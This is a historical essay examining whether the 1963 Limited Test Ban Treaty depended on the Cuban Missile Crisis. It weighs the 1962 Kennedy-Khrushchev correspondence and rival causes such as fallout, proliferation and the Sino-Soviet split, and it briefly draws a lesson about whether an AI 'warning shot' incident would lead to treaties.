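# Would there have been a 1963 nuclear test ban without the Cuban Missile Crisis? Causes, counterfactuals and the lesson for AI incidents

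## What was agreed in 1963, and what is being asked?

The 1963 test ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It was the first major arms control agreement between the two sides of the Cold War. Historians also call it the Partial or Limited Test Ban Treaty, because it left underground tests legal.

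The three governments had been arguing about a test ban since the 1950s, and in August 1962 Washington and London proposed a draft of nearly the same treaty. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Many accounts nonetheless present the treaty as a result of that scare, and people who hope that a near-disaster will push governments into binding agreements often cite it.

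### What the treaty bans and allows

The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964) has only five articles. Under Article I, each party promises not to carry out any nuclear weapon test or "other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, and to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control. The phrase "other nuclear explosion" rules out peaceful uses, such as blasting a harbour. In a report to President John F. Kennedy, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, Acting Secretary of State George Ball explained that without additional controls it was hard to tell a peaceful explosion from a weapon test. Underground explosions remain legal as long as they put no radioactive debris outside the borders of the state that conducts them.

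The treaty has no end date. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and each of the three original parties can veto amendments. The treaty provides for no inspectors or monitoring organisation and does not require parties to report anything. It also does not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. Kennedy's officials stressed this last point to the Senate, as Jacobson and Stein recount in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), which draws on interviews with many of the participants.

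The Senate consented to the treaty on 24 September 1963 by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October. More than 100 other countries signed while the three powers were still ratifying. France, China, Albania and Cuba refused. China exploded its first bomb, in the atmosphere, a year later. France kept testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980, according to Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

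The exception for underground tests got the negotiators past the problem of inspection, which had held them up for most of five years. When a bomb explodes in the open air, the wind carries some of its radioactive debris across borders, where other countries can sample it. A bomb that explodes deep underground may leave outsiders nothing to detect except a tremor, which can resemble an earthquake. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to work out how well a monitoring network could detect nuclear tests. Burr and Montford report in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) that the scientists thought 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, but only 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons.

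Instruments could not identify every tremor, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. In the early 1960s the United States usually asked for 20 visits a year to Soviet territory, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors. The Soviet Union, when it accepted visits at all, usually offered three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, regarded inspectors as spies and wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He was partly right about American motives, since Dwight Eisenhower, Kennedy's predecessor, had seen inspection in part as a way to open up Soviet society to outside observers.

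A ban confined to air, space and water needed none of this, because each side could detect the other's tests with its own instruments. Jacobson and Stein note that Senator Albert Gore had made that point about atmospheric tests in 1958. The United States offered such a ban in 1961 and again in 1962. But the ban left underground testing legal, and it continued for three more decades. According to Kimball and Boese, Kennedy won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, by promising them an aggressive underground programme.

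### From the first proposals to the signing

Fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion scatters, turned testing into a public issue. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini atoll in the Pacific was almost twice as powerful as expected. Its fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and gave the crew radiation sickness. Calls for a halt to testing followed within weeks.

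- 2 April 1954: India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposes a "standstill agreement" on tests. The entry appears in a declassified American paper, *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956).
- May 1955: The Soviet Union proposes an end to tests, as one item in a sweeping disarmament plan that would also close all foreign military bases. Washington was never going to accept the bases clause.
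- 31 October 1958: The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain open talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. From November all three observe a voluntary moratorium, with no treaty behind it.
- May 1960: Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris that might have produced a compromise collapses.
- September 1961: The Soviet Union breaks the moratorium. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offer a ban on atmospheric tests without inspections. Moscow declines, and Kennedy orders underground tests.
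- 25 April 1962: The United States resumes testing in the atmosphere.
- 27 August 1962: Washington and London put forward two drafts, one for a comprehensive ban on all tests and one for a three-environment ban that would leave underground tests alone.
- October 1962: The Cuban Missile Crisis.
- 15 to 25 July 1963: Negotiators in Moscow agree on a three-environment ban.
- 5 August 1963: The foreign ministers sign it.

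The crisis lasted thirteen days. In mid-October 1962 American spy planes photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba, within reach of American cities. Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October, ordered a naval blockade of the island and made clear that he was ready to use force. Over the following days Soviet ships approached the blockade line, American commanders prepared for air strikes and an invasion, and Soviet forces in Cuba shot down a U-2, killing its pilot. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also promised, in secret, to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* quotes Khrushchev's later description of the two powers as squared off, "each with its finger on the button", and discusses the private letters in which he and Kennedy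 took up the test ban again.

Most short histories present the treaty as a consequence of the crisis. The historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin writes in *Two faces of the Limited Test Ban Treaty* that negotiators "got serious about arms control" after coming to the brink. *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022), on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, makes the stronger claim that the crisis made it "possible, even necessary" for the three governments to negotiate and sign. But the same essay later lists the crisis as only one of three factors, along with worldwide opposition to atmospheric tests and the hope of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

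Other accounts leave out the missile crisis. The State Department narrative that Atomic Archive reprints covers the period from the first hydrogen bombs to the signing without mentioning it. The list of milestones that Time's editors compiled in the summer of 1963 for the magazine's *Test Ban Chronology* skips from January 1962 to February 1963. That list mostly records offers and refusals, but it includes the U-2 affair of 1960, so the editors were willing to include an outside shock when they thought it had affected the talks. Their omission of the crisis is only weak evidence, however, because they were writing within weeks of the events and much of the two leaders' correspondence was still secret.

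### Four questions in one

These accounts agree almost entirely about what happened but disagree, mostly implicitly, about what would have happened without the crisis. Claims about what would have happened are counterfactuals. *Counterfactuals*, by the philosopher Julian Reiss, gives their general form as "Had A been, C would have been". A, the antecedent, is the supposed change to the past, and C, the consequent, is what would have followed. Here the antecedent is the absence of the crisis, and the consequent is some statement about a test ban.

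The existence of the test ban treaty does not settle whether there would have been one without the missile crisis. It shows only that if the crisis did not produce the treaty, something else did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the difference with a standard pair of examples. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody shot the president. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a different claim and, as far as anyone knows, a false one.

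Small changes to the antecedent can also reverse the answer. The encyclopedia gives the example of a match that would have lit had I struck it, but not had I struck it in a room without oxygen. "No crisis" has the same problem. It could mean that Khrushchev never sent the missiles, or that he sent them and Kennedy decided to live with them. Neither case involves a confrontation in October 1962, but in the second, Soviet missiles are still in Cuba in the summer of 1963, and it is hard to picture two-thirds of the Senate voting for a treaty with Moscow while they are there.

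Even with the antecedent fixed, "did the crisis cause the treaty?" can mean at least four things:

1. Without the crisis, would the nuclear powers have agreed on any test ban at all, of whatever scope and at whatever date?
2. Would they have agreed on this one, a three-environment ban with no inspectors?
3. Would they have done so by the end of 1963?
4. Did the crisis make the treaty more probable than it would otherwise have been?

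If the question is whether there would have been a test ban of any kind at any date, someone can answer yes while knowing almost nothing about Cuba. Pressure over fallout had been building since 1954. Burr and Montford write that in the spring of 1960 negotiators came close to a rather different treaty, which would have banned all but small underground tests and put a temporary moratorium on those. In 1996 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a comprehensive ban, although it has still not come into force.

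The limited treaty of 1963 was nobody's declared first choice. Kennedy instructed his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to seek the most comprehensive ban he could get, and the treaty's preamble still names an end to all tests as the goal. Anyone who credits the crisis with this particular treaty therefore has to explain how the crisis helped persuade governments to settle for less. The inspection dispute may already have been pushing them toward a limited ban. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the State Department's digest of its records on arms control for these years, records that American officials had concluded by August 1962 that a limited treaty might be more feasible. The Soviet negotiators who accepted one in July 1963 worked from the Western draft of August 1962 and asked for two changes.

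The date matters because the leaders and the circumstances soon changed. An assassin killed Kennedy in November 1963. In October 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues removed him, and in the same week China tested its first nuclear bomb. A treaty delayed two years from the summer of 1963 would have needed the support of different leaders, in a world with a fifth nuclear power, and might never have been agreed.

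Probability is the loosest of the four standards and likely the one people have in mind when they call the crisis an "impetus". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a three-environment ban by the end of 1963 had a 60 percent chance without the crisis and a 90 percent chance with it. The crisis then raised the chance by half, which is a large effect, but the treaty would probably have arrived without it. A historian who says the crisis mattered and one who says the treaty was coming anyway could both be right.

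A crisis can also make a test ban less likely. The U-2 affair was another dangerous moment between the same two powers, and it wrecked Eisenhower's best chance of a ban. The testing moratorium broke down in September 1961, during a confrontation over West Berlin. These cases give little reason to think that danger by itself makes governments more willing to stop testing, so the claim that the Cuban crisis helped needs evidence from the historical record.

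The answer matters to anyone who expects a disaster to produce a treaty. In debates about artificial intelligence, this expectation often centres on a "warning shot", an incident or demonstration short of global catastrophe that makes the extreme risks vivid enough for governments to accept legally binding limits on what states or companies may build or do. If there would have been no test ban without the Cuban Missile Crisis, the case gives that hope some support. If a ban was already close, more of the credit belongs to the years of argument over inspection and to the draft treaty written before the crisis, and we should expect an incident in a field with no such draft to achieve less. The effect of an incident also depends on how likely a treaty was beforehand, since raising a 60 percent chance by half takes it to 90 percent, while raising a 2 percent chance by half takes it only to 3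 percent.

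## How close was a test ban before the crisis?

By early October 1962, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union already agreed on the core of the 1963 treaty, a ban without inspectors on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They disagreed about whether to pause underground tests too while they negotiated over them. Historians know fairly precisely how far apart they were, because Kennedy and Khrushchev argued about it in private letters and Kennedy taped discussions of it with his advisers.

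### The near-agreement of 1960

The three governments had come close to a ban once before, in the spring of 1960, when they were negotiating a "threshold" ban on all but small underground tests. According to Burr and Montford, the negotiators left the leaders two issues to settle at the Paris summit in May: how many inspections each country would accept, and how long the moratorium on the small tests would last. After Soviet forces shot down the U-2 on 1 May, the summit collapsed, ending the chance of a deal.

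The two open issues, the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium, were the hard ones. The governments never agreed on a number of inspections in the next three years, and they disagreed about the moratorium again in 1962. Eisenhower's officials would have settled for an imperfect monitoring system, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. The U-2 affair took away the leaders' chance to resolve these issues, but it is much less clear whether they would have succeeded.

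Over the next two years, a ban that covered underground tests became less likely. In late 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its earlier acceptance of some inspections and insisted that each side's own instruments were enough to verify a ban. The voluntary moratorium on testing had also just collapsed. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes the moratorium as a success that ended in failure. Its collapse left American officials unwilling to accept another halt they could not verify.

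The prospects for a three-environment ban improved over the same period. In April 1959 Eisenhower offered to ban atmospheric tests, but the Soviet Union refused and held out for a comprehensive ban. By September 1962 Khrushchev was conditionally willing to sign a similar ban.

### The two Western drafts of August 1962

On 27 August 1962 the American and British delegates, Arthur Dean and Joseph Godber, presented two draft treaties to the eighteen-nation disarmament conference in Geneva. Dean explained them the next day to a closed sub-committee of the three nuclear powers. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962) contains the sub-committee's discussion.

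The comprehensive draft would have set up an international commission to collect readings from seismic stations. If the readings could not explain a tremor on Soviet soil, the United States or Britain could ask for an inspection, up to a fixed number each year. Godber said the number in dispute was about ten at most. To calm fears of spying, Dean was willing to have Soviet pilots fly the inspectors in Soviet planes, along routes Moscow chose.

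The three-environment draft had none of this machinery. A party could withdraw if it believed another party had cheated, or if a test by an outside country or an untraceable explosion endangered its security. Dean and Godber preferred the comprehensive draft, but their governments were ready to sign either.

The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, rejected both the same day. He attacked the three-environment draft as an attempt to legalise underground testing, according to a Reuters dispatch in New Zealand's Press, *Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals* (1962).

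Kuznetsov gave fuller reasons in the sub-committee on the 28th, some of them taken from Dean. Eleven days earlier Dean had argued that even small underground tests could yield new tactical weapons, better triggers for large bombs and perhaps a new type of bomb, and so were too important to leave unchecked. Kuznetsov argued instead that if underground tests were that valuable, a treaty that allowed them would let the arms race continue, and the Soviet Union would have to keep testing as well. Godber replied that banning three kinds of test would not make the fourth any more legal than it already was. He compared the four environments to four unmarried mothers, three of whom had found husbands, an analogy Kuznetsov said was out of place.

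At the same meeting Dean ruled out a moratorium on underground tests without inspection, a compromise that Khrushchev would soon propose. To Dean this amounted to an unverified treaty, and the events of September 1961 had shown that such a commitment could not be relied on. He added that a country could muffle quite large explosions by setting them off in loose gravel or soil, and that his scientists saw no prospect of instruments good enough to make inspections unnecessary.

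### Khrushchev's letter of 28 September

Khrushchev soon softened Kuznetsov's refusal, though by less than some accounts suggest. According to *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*, on the website JFK: The Last Speech, he accepted the three-environment ban on 4 September. But in his 28 September letter, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), he reminded Kennedy that in their earlier exchange he had already asked for underground tests to stop while negotiations on them continued.

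Khrushchev's first choice was still a ban on all tests. To make that easier, he offered to allow two or three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil, adopting an idea that two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney, had suggested that month at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of meetings between scientists from both sides of the Cold War.

If the West was not ready for a comprehensive ban, he would sign a three-environment one. But he wrote that it was "impossible to agree" to this if the United States intended to go on testing underground. The public would think that the arms race was ending while both sides went on improving their bombs, and the Soviet Union would then have to keep testing too, in the atmosphere. He proposed a way round the difficulty:

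1. The nuclear powers sign the three-environment ban.
2. They commit themselves not to test underground for a fixed term, "for instance" five years, while they negotiate a permanent end to those tests.
3. If the term runs out without an agreement and the United States insists on testing underground again, the Soviet Union is free to resume tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The last step of Khrushchev's plan was as much of a problem for Kennedy as the moratorium itself. If the United States had tested underground after the five years, Moscow would have been released from the whole treaty. The Western draft allowed underground tests, and none of its grounds for withdrawal covered an American one.

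Khrushchev knew that the Soviet Union's resumption of testing in 1961 would count against him, and he spent several paragraphs denying that his government had broken any promise. He argued that there had never been an agreement on a moratorium, that each government had stopped testing by its own choice, and that Eisenhower had announced in December 1959 that the United States no longer felt bound. He was right on the legal point, but it was an awkward argument to make while asking for another moratorium. The new one would at least have been a formal commitment, though just as hard to check.

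### Kennedy's answer

Kennedy went through the letter on 29 September with Llewellyn Thompson and Charles Bohlen, both former ambassadors to Moscow. He taped the conversation, which Naftali, Zelikow and colleagues transcribe in *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*.

Khrushchev surprised them by saying he was pleased that Kennedy now seemed to accept an underground moratorium in principle. Bohlen protested that the United States had never agreed to one. Kennedy suspected that the impression came from his brother Robert, the attorney general, who had met the Soviet ambassador on 18 September and had perhaps mentioned a six-month moratorium. "We propose six months; they propose five years," Kennedy said. Thompson guessed that the Soviets would settle for three years and doubted that they would go below two and a half. Kennedy saw little advantage in that either, since nobody would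 be policing it.

He also asked why Moscow would not simply accept a ban on atmospheric tests, and whether it was because the Soviets could not test underground as well as the Americans could. Bohlen thought it might be, but also suggested that the Soviets had some objection of principle or feared a trick by American scientists.

Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, joined them later. Kennedy read him the passage on seismic stations without revealing who had written it. Wiesner said that two or three stations would be useless and that the system would need many, perhaps a hundred or more. Yet when Bohlen asked how valuable underground tests were, Wiesner said that he did not think them "terribly valuable" and that Kennedy seemed to agree. He said the trouble was "a political problem here at home". This is one adviser's aside, but it suggests that the White House worried less about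 losing the tests than about defending an unverified promise to Congress and the public.

Kennedy replied on 8 October in the *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. He wrote that the two governments were "within striking distance" of a three-environment ban and should try to finish it by 1 January 1963. He refused the moratorium because an agreement on underground tests, if possible at all, should not take five years, and because he could not justify sending the Senate a treaty that the parties would discard if the underground talks failed. For a comprehensive ban, he still wanted more stations and a "modest number" of inspections. The negotiators were due to resume work on 12 November.

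This refusal was milder than Dean's, because both of Kennedy's objections were to Khrushchev's particular terms, while Dean had rejected any uninspected moratorium. A shorter halt that left the rest of the treaty in force if talks failed would have met both objections. Kennedy may have left room for such a compromise on purpose, but he made no counter-offer, and on the tape he shows little interest in making one. "Striking distance" is also probably somewhat exaggerated, since Kennedy wanted Khrushchev to drop a condition and it helped to tell him that they had nearly agreed.

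### What still divided them

| | Khrushchev, 28 September 1962 | Kennedy, 8 October 1962 | Treaty of August 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| International inspection of that ban | None | None | None |
| Underground tests | Halted for a fixed term, such as five years, without inspectors | No five-year halt; talks continue | Legal, with no time limit |
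| If no underground ban follows | Soviet Union may test in the atmosphere again | Three-environment ban stays in force | Three-environment ban stays in force |

Khrushchev had still not answered when the crisis began, according to *JFK: The Last Speech*. The Geneva talks continued anyway. The sub-committee held its twenty-fourth meeting on 28 August and was still meeting on 18 October, the date on the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final verbatim record of the 36th meeting* (1962). CIA analysts had found the missiles on film three days earlier.

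The one open issue was not necessarily small, because negotiators often leave the hardest for last. Thompson thought the five years was an opening bid, and someone on the American side had apparently talked about six months, so the two sides could conceivably have settled on a year or two. But the United States had joined an unverified halt in 1958, had seen Moscow end it in 1961, and was now refusing another. Khrushchev had told Kennedy flatly that he could not sign without one.

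Burr and Montford write that Khrushchev rejected a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. In July he signalled that he would accept one that left out underground tests, according to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats. The treaty that the United States and Britain signed in August 1963 was much the same as the one they had offered in August 1962, before the crisis. The crisis therefore cannot be the reason Kennedy and Macmillan were willing to sign a three-environment ban. The remaining question is why Khrushchev dropped the moratorium condition.

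He may have changed his mind because of the crisis, because he was worried about China and West Germany, or because negotiators failed that winter to agree on a number of inspections, which put the comprehensive ban he preferred out of reach.

### Was the letter a cover for the missiles?

All of this assumes that Khrushchev's offer was sincere, which the timing of the missile deployment gives reason to doubt. CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964) places the deployment of the strategic missiles in September and early October 1962, while he was writing to Kennedy about a test ban. According to JFK: The Last Speech, which relies mainly on a history by Serhii Plokhy, sixty nuclear charges arrived in Cuba on 4 October. The first launch pad was ready on 8 October, the day Kennedy wrote of "striking distance". Perhaps Khrushchev was offering a treaty to keep Washington calm until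 the missiles were in place. If so, the two sides were much further apart than the letters suggest, and whatever changed his mind in 1963 must have had a larger effect.

Other parts of the letter fit this reading. Khrushchev protested that Kennedy had, without provocation, asked Congress for authority to call up 150,000 reservists. He complained about American planes buzzing Soviet ships, even though Soviet ships were then carrying weapons to Cuba. He also promised to do nothing about West Berlin until after the American elections and proposed resuming talks in the second half of November, a passage that the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the letter singles out. By then he would have expected to have working missiles in Cuba. Since he was deceiving Kennedy about Cuba in the same letter, his assurances of good faith on testing deserve very little weight.

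Khrushchev's negotiating position is better evidence of whether he was sincere, because it did not depend on Cuba. The Soviet Union had proposed a comprehensive ban without international inspection in November 1961, and in August, before the letter, Kuznetsov had objected to leaving underground tests legal. Khrushchev also did not choose the timing, since he was responding to Western drafts. He kept pursuing a test ban after the missiles were gone, when he would have had no reason to keep up a ruse from the autumn of 1962. In December he dropped his absolute opposition to inspections, as the Arms Control Association recounts, and he held out against a limited ban for months after that. His persistence does not prove that the offer was sincere before the crisis, because the crisis could have made it sincere.

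The moratorium condition is harder to interpret. If Khrushchev had only wanted to lull Kennedy, he could have accepted the Western draft in principle and let the lawyers argue until November. Instead, he demanded something that Dean had already publicly refused, and surrounded the demand with angry passages about Cuba, which were unlikely to draw attention away from the island. But because Kennedy was likely to refuse, the demand also let Khrushchev avoid signing anything soon, while Soviet forces were in the middle of a series of large atmospheric tests.

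Most likely, the terms were real Soviet policy and Khrushchev also found it convenient to be discussing them that September. Soviet records would test this better than the letters do. Minutes of the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, might show whether his colleagues debated the five-year moratorium as a serious proposal or as a way to buy time. Khrushchev had promised that if Kennedy agreed, Soviet delegates would "at once" receive instructions to start drafting, so it would also help to know whether anyone in Moscow had prepared those instructions.

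The military's test plans for 1963 would also help show whether the government hoped to sign by 1 January. If it did, it would have hurried to finish its atmospheric tests by then. Plans for more such tests in 1963 would be weaker evidence of bad faith, since a cautious general staff would have drawn them up in case the talks failed.

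## What else could have produced a test ban?

At least six things besides the crisis could have pushed the three governments toward a test ban. They are public alarm at fallout, fear that more countries would get the bomb, the small military sacrifice required by a ban that allowed underground tests, the end of the large test series of 1961 and 1962, Soviet worry about West Germany, and the Soviet Union's quarrel with China.

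Most of these motives are older than the crisis, but a motive can exist for years without producing a treaty, and the crisis could have strengthened an old one. For each motive, we therefore need to know whether it existed before October 1962, whether it was strong enough to produce a treaty alone, and whether the crisis changed it. Motives that were too weak alone might still have been enough together.

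### Fallout

Fallout worried governments from 1954 on, mainly because it hurt their reputations. In May of that year, Eisenhower told his National Security Council that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians on the spot. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he said (quoted in Burr and Montford). Hamblin argues that evidence of harm to health hardly moved the nuclear powers. All three rushed to fit in tests before the 1958 moratorium. The Soviet Union carried out 138 more in 1961 and 1962, years after the chemist Linus Pauling had taken a petition from more than nine thousand scientists to the United Nations.

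Eight years of alarm over fallout had produced a moratorium but no treaty, so that alarm was not enough by itself. It does help explain the treaty's scope, since banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater prevents most fallout without reducing either side's arsenal.

The crisis probably had little effect on the public's fear of fallout. Burr and Montford write that it renewed public concern about nuclear war, but that is different from fear of strontium-90 in food. The record number of tests in 1961 and 1962 gave people a more direct reason to worry about fallout.

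### The spread of nuclear weapons

By 1961 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American officials expected China and Israel to follow. In August 1962, before the crisis, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Soviet ambassador that both their countries would be better off if no other state developed nuclear weapons. Kennedy's best-known warning, that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, came after the crisis, in March 1963.

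This fear gave Washington a strong reason to want a comprehensive ban but a weaker reason to want a three-environment ban, which would still let a new nuclear power develop its weapons underground. According to Burr and Montford, some of Kennedy's advisers doubted a limited ban for this reason but thought it worth trying. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judges that the limited ban did slow the spread of nuclear weapons somewhat by making tests much more expensive.

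The crisis began with nuclear missiles in an allied country, which could have increased the fear on both sides. Still, the Americans made the same argument in 1963 that Rusk had made the summer before. That argument had already led Kennedy to offer a treaty before the crisis, but it cannot explain why Khrushchev accepted one.

### The military price and the finished tests

Governments are more willing to sign a ban that requires them to give up little, but they still need a reason to sign. The American military also thought this ban would be a significant sacrifice. According to the Office of the Historian, the Joint Chiefs pressed for a return to testing in 1961. In April 1963 they were still arguing that only tests "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead.

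In August 1963 the Soviet government answered Chinese criticism of the treaty by pointing out that Moscow could still test underground and build up its stockpiles, according to a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. But Khrushchev had refused a ban on those terms in September 1962, and the crisis did not change how little it would restrict the Soviet military, so the light restrictions do not explain his change of mind.

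Of the other possible causes, only the end of the test series was not yet in place in October 1962. The two sides together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, and the Soviet series was still running when Khrushchev wrote his September letter. Once it ended, his generals had less to lose from a halt to testing.

Soviet leaders had linked a halt in testing to completing their own tests before. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) notes that Moscow announced its unilateral halt of March 1958 soon after completing a major series. That October, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Chinese ambassador about a secret fallback offer, according to the ambassador's report (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1958). Moscow would stop testing for five years, but only after it had matched the number of tests the West had carried out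 since March.

The end of the Soviet test series is hard to separate from the crisis as a cause, because both came late in 1962 and both could explain a softer Soviet position in 1963. There is no sign that the crisis changed the testing schedule. But finishing the series explains only why Khrushchev could give up atmospheric tests, not why he stopped insisting that the Americans give up underground ones.

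### West Germany

The Soviet Union had been trying to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands since the 1950s. At a conference on surprise attack in 1958, its delegates proposed that neither part of Germany should hold modern weapons of mass destruction. They were ready to accept foreign officers at 28 control posts in the Soviet bloc, including six in the Soviet Union. Clemens and Griffiths cite a contemporary judgement that this was a concession, though not a large one, to keep Germany non-nuclear.

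Under Kennedy, the worry extended to Washington's proposed multilateral force, a fleet carrying nuclear weapons that West Germany and other European allies would help run. Kennedy's officials meant the fleet to contain any German wish for a bomb, but Moscow thought it would bring West Germany closer to getting one. A test ban would have made it harder for West Germany to develop its own bomb, provided it signed, but would not have stopped the fleet.

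If Germany had been Khrushchev's main reason for a test ban, he should have welcomed talk of a wider agreement against spreading nuclear weapons. But in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, sent from Moscow on 18 July 1963, Harriman reported that Khrushchev and Gromyko had brushed the subject off several times. Harriman expected them to bring up the multilateral force if he pressed, so they were still worried about Germany, but they were not using the test ban talks to address that worry. The crisis seems to have left it much as it was.

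### Harriman's telegram

In the same telegram, Harriman wrote that Khrushchev wanted a test ban "at this time" because his "first preoccupation is his battle with ChiComs" (the Chinese Communists), and above all its effect on Soviet leadership of the world communist movement.

Harriman thought Khrushchev could not persuade China to join the treaty and would therefore try to get nearly everybody else to sign. China would then stand alone on an issue that people felt strongly about in poorer countries, where Moscow and Beijing were competing for followers. This would also explain why Khrushchev was so keen for France to sign. Harriman's main evidence was a conversation with Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of Pravda, who had told him that "all 130 countries" should join and that China would then face extremely great pressure, particularly from Africa.

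The telegram is better evidence of what Harriman, an experienced negotiator, suspected than of what Khrushchev thought. Harriman called the theory "still too nebulous to accept". Kennedy had instructed him to sound out the Russians about China, so he was looking for such a motive. He admitted that he had raised the subject with Khrushchev and Gromyko whenever he could, without result. The State Department also notes that Khrushchev had made clear at the first meeting, on 15 July, that he was ready for a three-environment ban.

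Nine days after the telegram, Harriman gave the press a slightly different account, saying it was "fairly plain" that Khrushchev wanted to show the Chinese that coexistence with the West could produce results (Real Time 1960s, *Harriman nuclear test ban received in Moscow with real rejoicing*, a reposted news report). Any treaty with Washington would have done that, whereas isolating China required many countries to sign.

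Others at the talks thought China was a smaller part of the Soviet motive. *Memorandum from Barnett to Sullivan, July 30* reports that Duncan Wilson, a Foreign Office official in the British delegation, saw the motive as one part anxiety about the Chinese, one part desire to save money and one part real desire for better relations with the West. Khrushchev did open the first meeting by talking about the burden of military spending, according to Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. *Moscow and Arms Control* (Clemens, 1965) ranks the military balance with the West first among the influences on Soviet arms control policy, but also treats China as important.

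So China was probably one of Khrushchev's main reasons for wanting a test ban in July 1963, and perhaps the most important. Harriman's telegram doesn't show how long it had been a reason. Harriman reports that Zhukov told him in 1962 that a test ban was imminent and that world opinion would force China to join, but he gives no month, so the remark may date from after the crisis.

### Was the quarrel with China older than the crisis?

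The conflict between a test ban and a Chinese bomb predated the missile crisis by at least three years. In June 1959 the Soviet party leadership refused to give China a sample atomic bomb and its technical data, citing the Geneva test ban talks. In its letter of refusal (the Wilson Center's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee*, 1959), the leadership warned that the talks might collapse if the West found out. It added that once a ban existed, a Chinese test could give Western countries grounds to abandon it. Clemens thinks that after 1959 Moscow had decided to pursue its own course toward the West whatever China thought.

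Relations got much worse in the two months before the crisis. CIA's *The State of Sino-Soviet Relations at the New Year* (1963), a staff study dated 7 January, follows the decline week by week:

- From 23 August 1962 the Chinese foreign minister, Chen Yi, hinted in a series of speeches that Moscow was engaged in subversion.
- On 4 September Beijing reportedly protested against Soviet talks with the United States on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.
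- On 9 September the People's Daily, the Chinese party newspaper, suggested for the first time that a break with Khrushchev was inevitable.
- Later that month China had the last two Soviet consulates on its territory closed.
- On 13 October Albania, China's ally, openly called for a split in the communist movement.

This turn had largely domestic causes. *Mao Zedong and the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (Fardella, 2014) traces it to Mao's fight with party colleagues who blamed him for the Great Leap Forward, his disastrous economic campaign. In August 1962 Mao began to link these colleagues with Khrushchev, so that attacking Soviet "revisionism" also meant attacking them.

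China also made the same complaint about nuclear agreements before and after the crisis. On 12 October 1962 its leaders objected that a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would bind China "by the hands and feet", according to Prozumenschikov's *The Sino-Indian Conflict, the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Sino-Soviet Split*, which is based on Soviet party archives. Ten months later Peking Radio called the test ban an attempt to "bind China hand and foot", NZPA-Reuter reported in *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*.

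### Did the crisis make the quarrel worse?

The Soviet Union's split with China is hard to treat as a rival explanation for the treaty. If the missile crisis drove Moscow and Beijing apart, and their estrangement then led Khrushchev to sign, the crisis produced the treaty through that split.

On 25 October 1962, with war apparently close, Pravda dropped its neutrality in China's border war with India and sided with China. Khrushchev hoped for Chinese support over Cuba in return, and at first he got some. After he agreed to withdraw the missiles, the Chinese press compared his retreat to the Munich agreement of 1938, and Beijing organised four days of demonstrations at the Cuban embassy that, by its own count, drew more than five million people. On 5 November Pravda returned to neutrality. Prozumenschikov calls that October the turning point that began the open Sino-Soviet split.

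The CIA study also dates the change in Soviet behaviour to the same point. Moscow had answered the Chinese attacks of September with restraint, and the CIA's analysts thought it had not decided how hard to hit back. The Chinese onslaught over Cuba and India helped it decide. At four European party congresses in November and early December, Soviet allies attacked the Chinese position with growing force.

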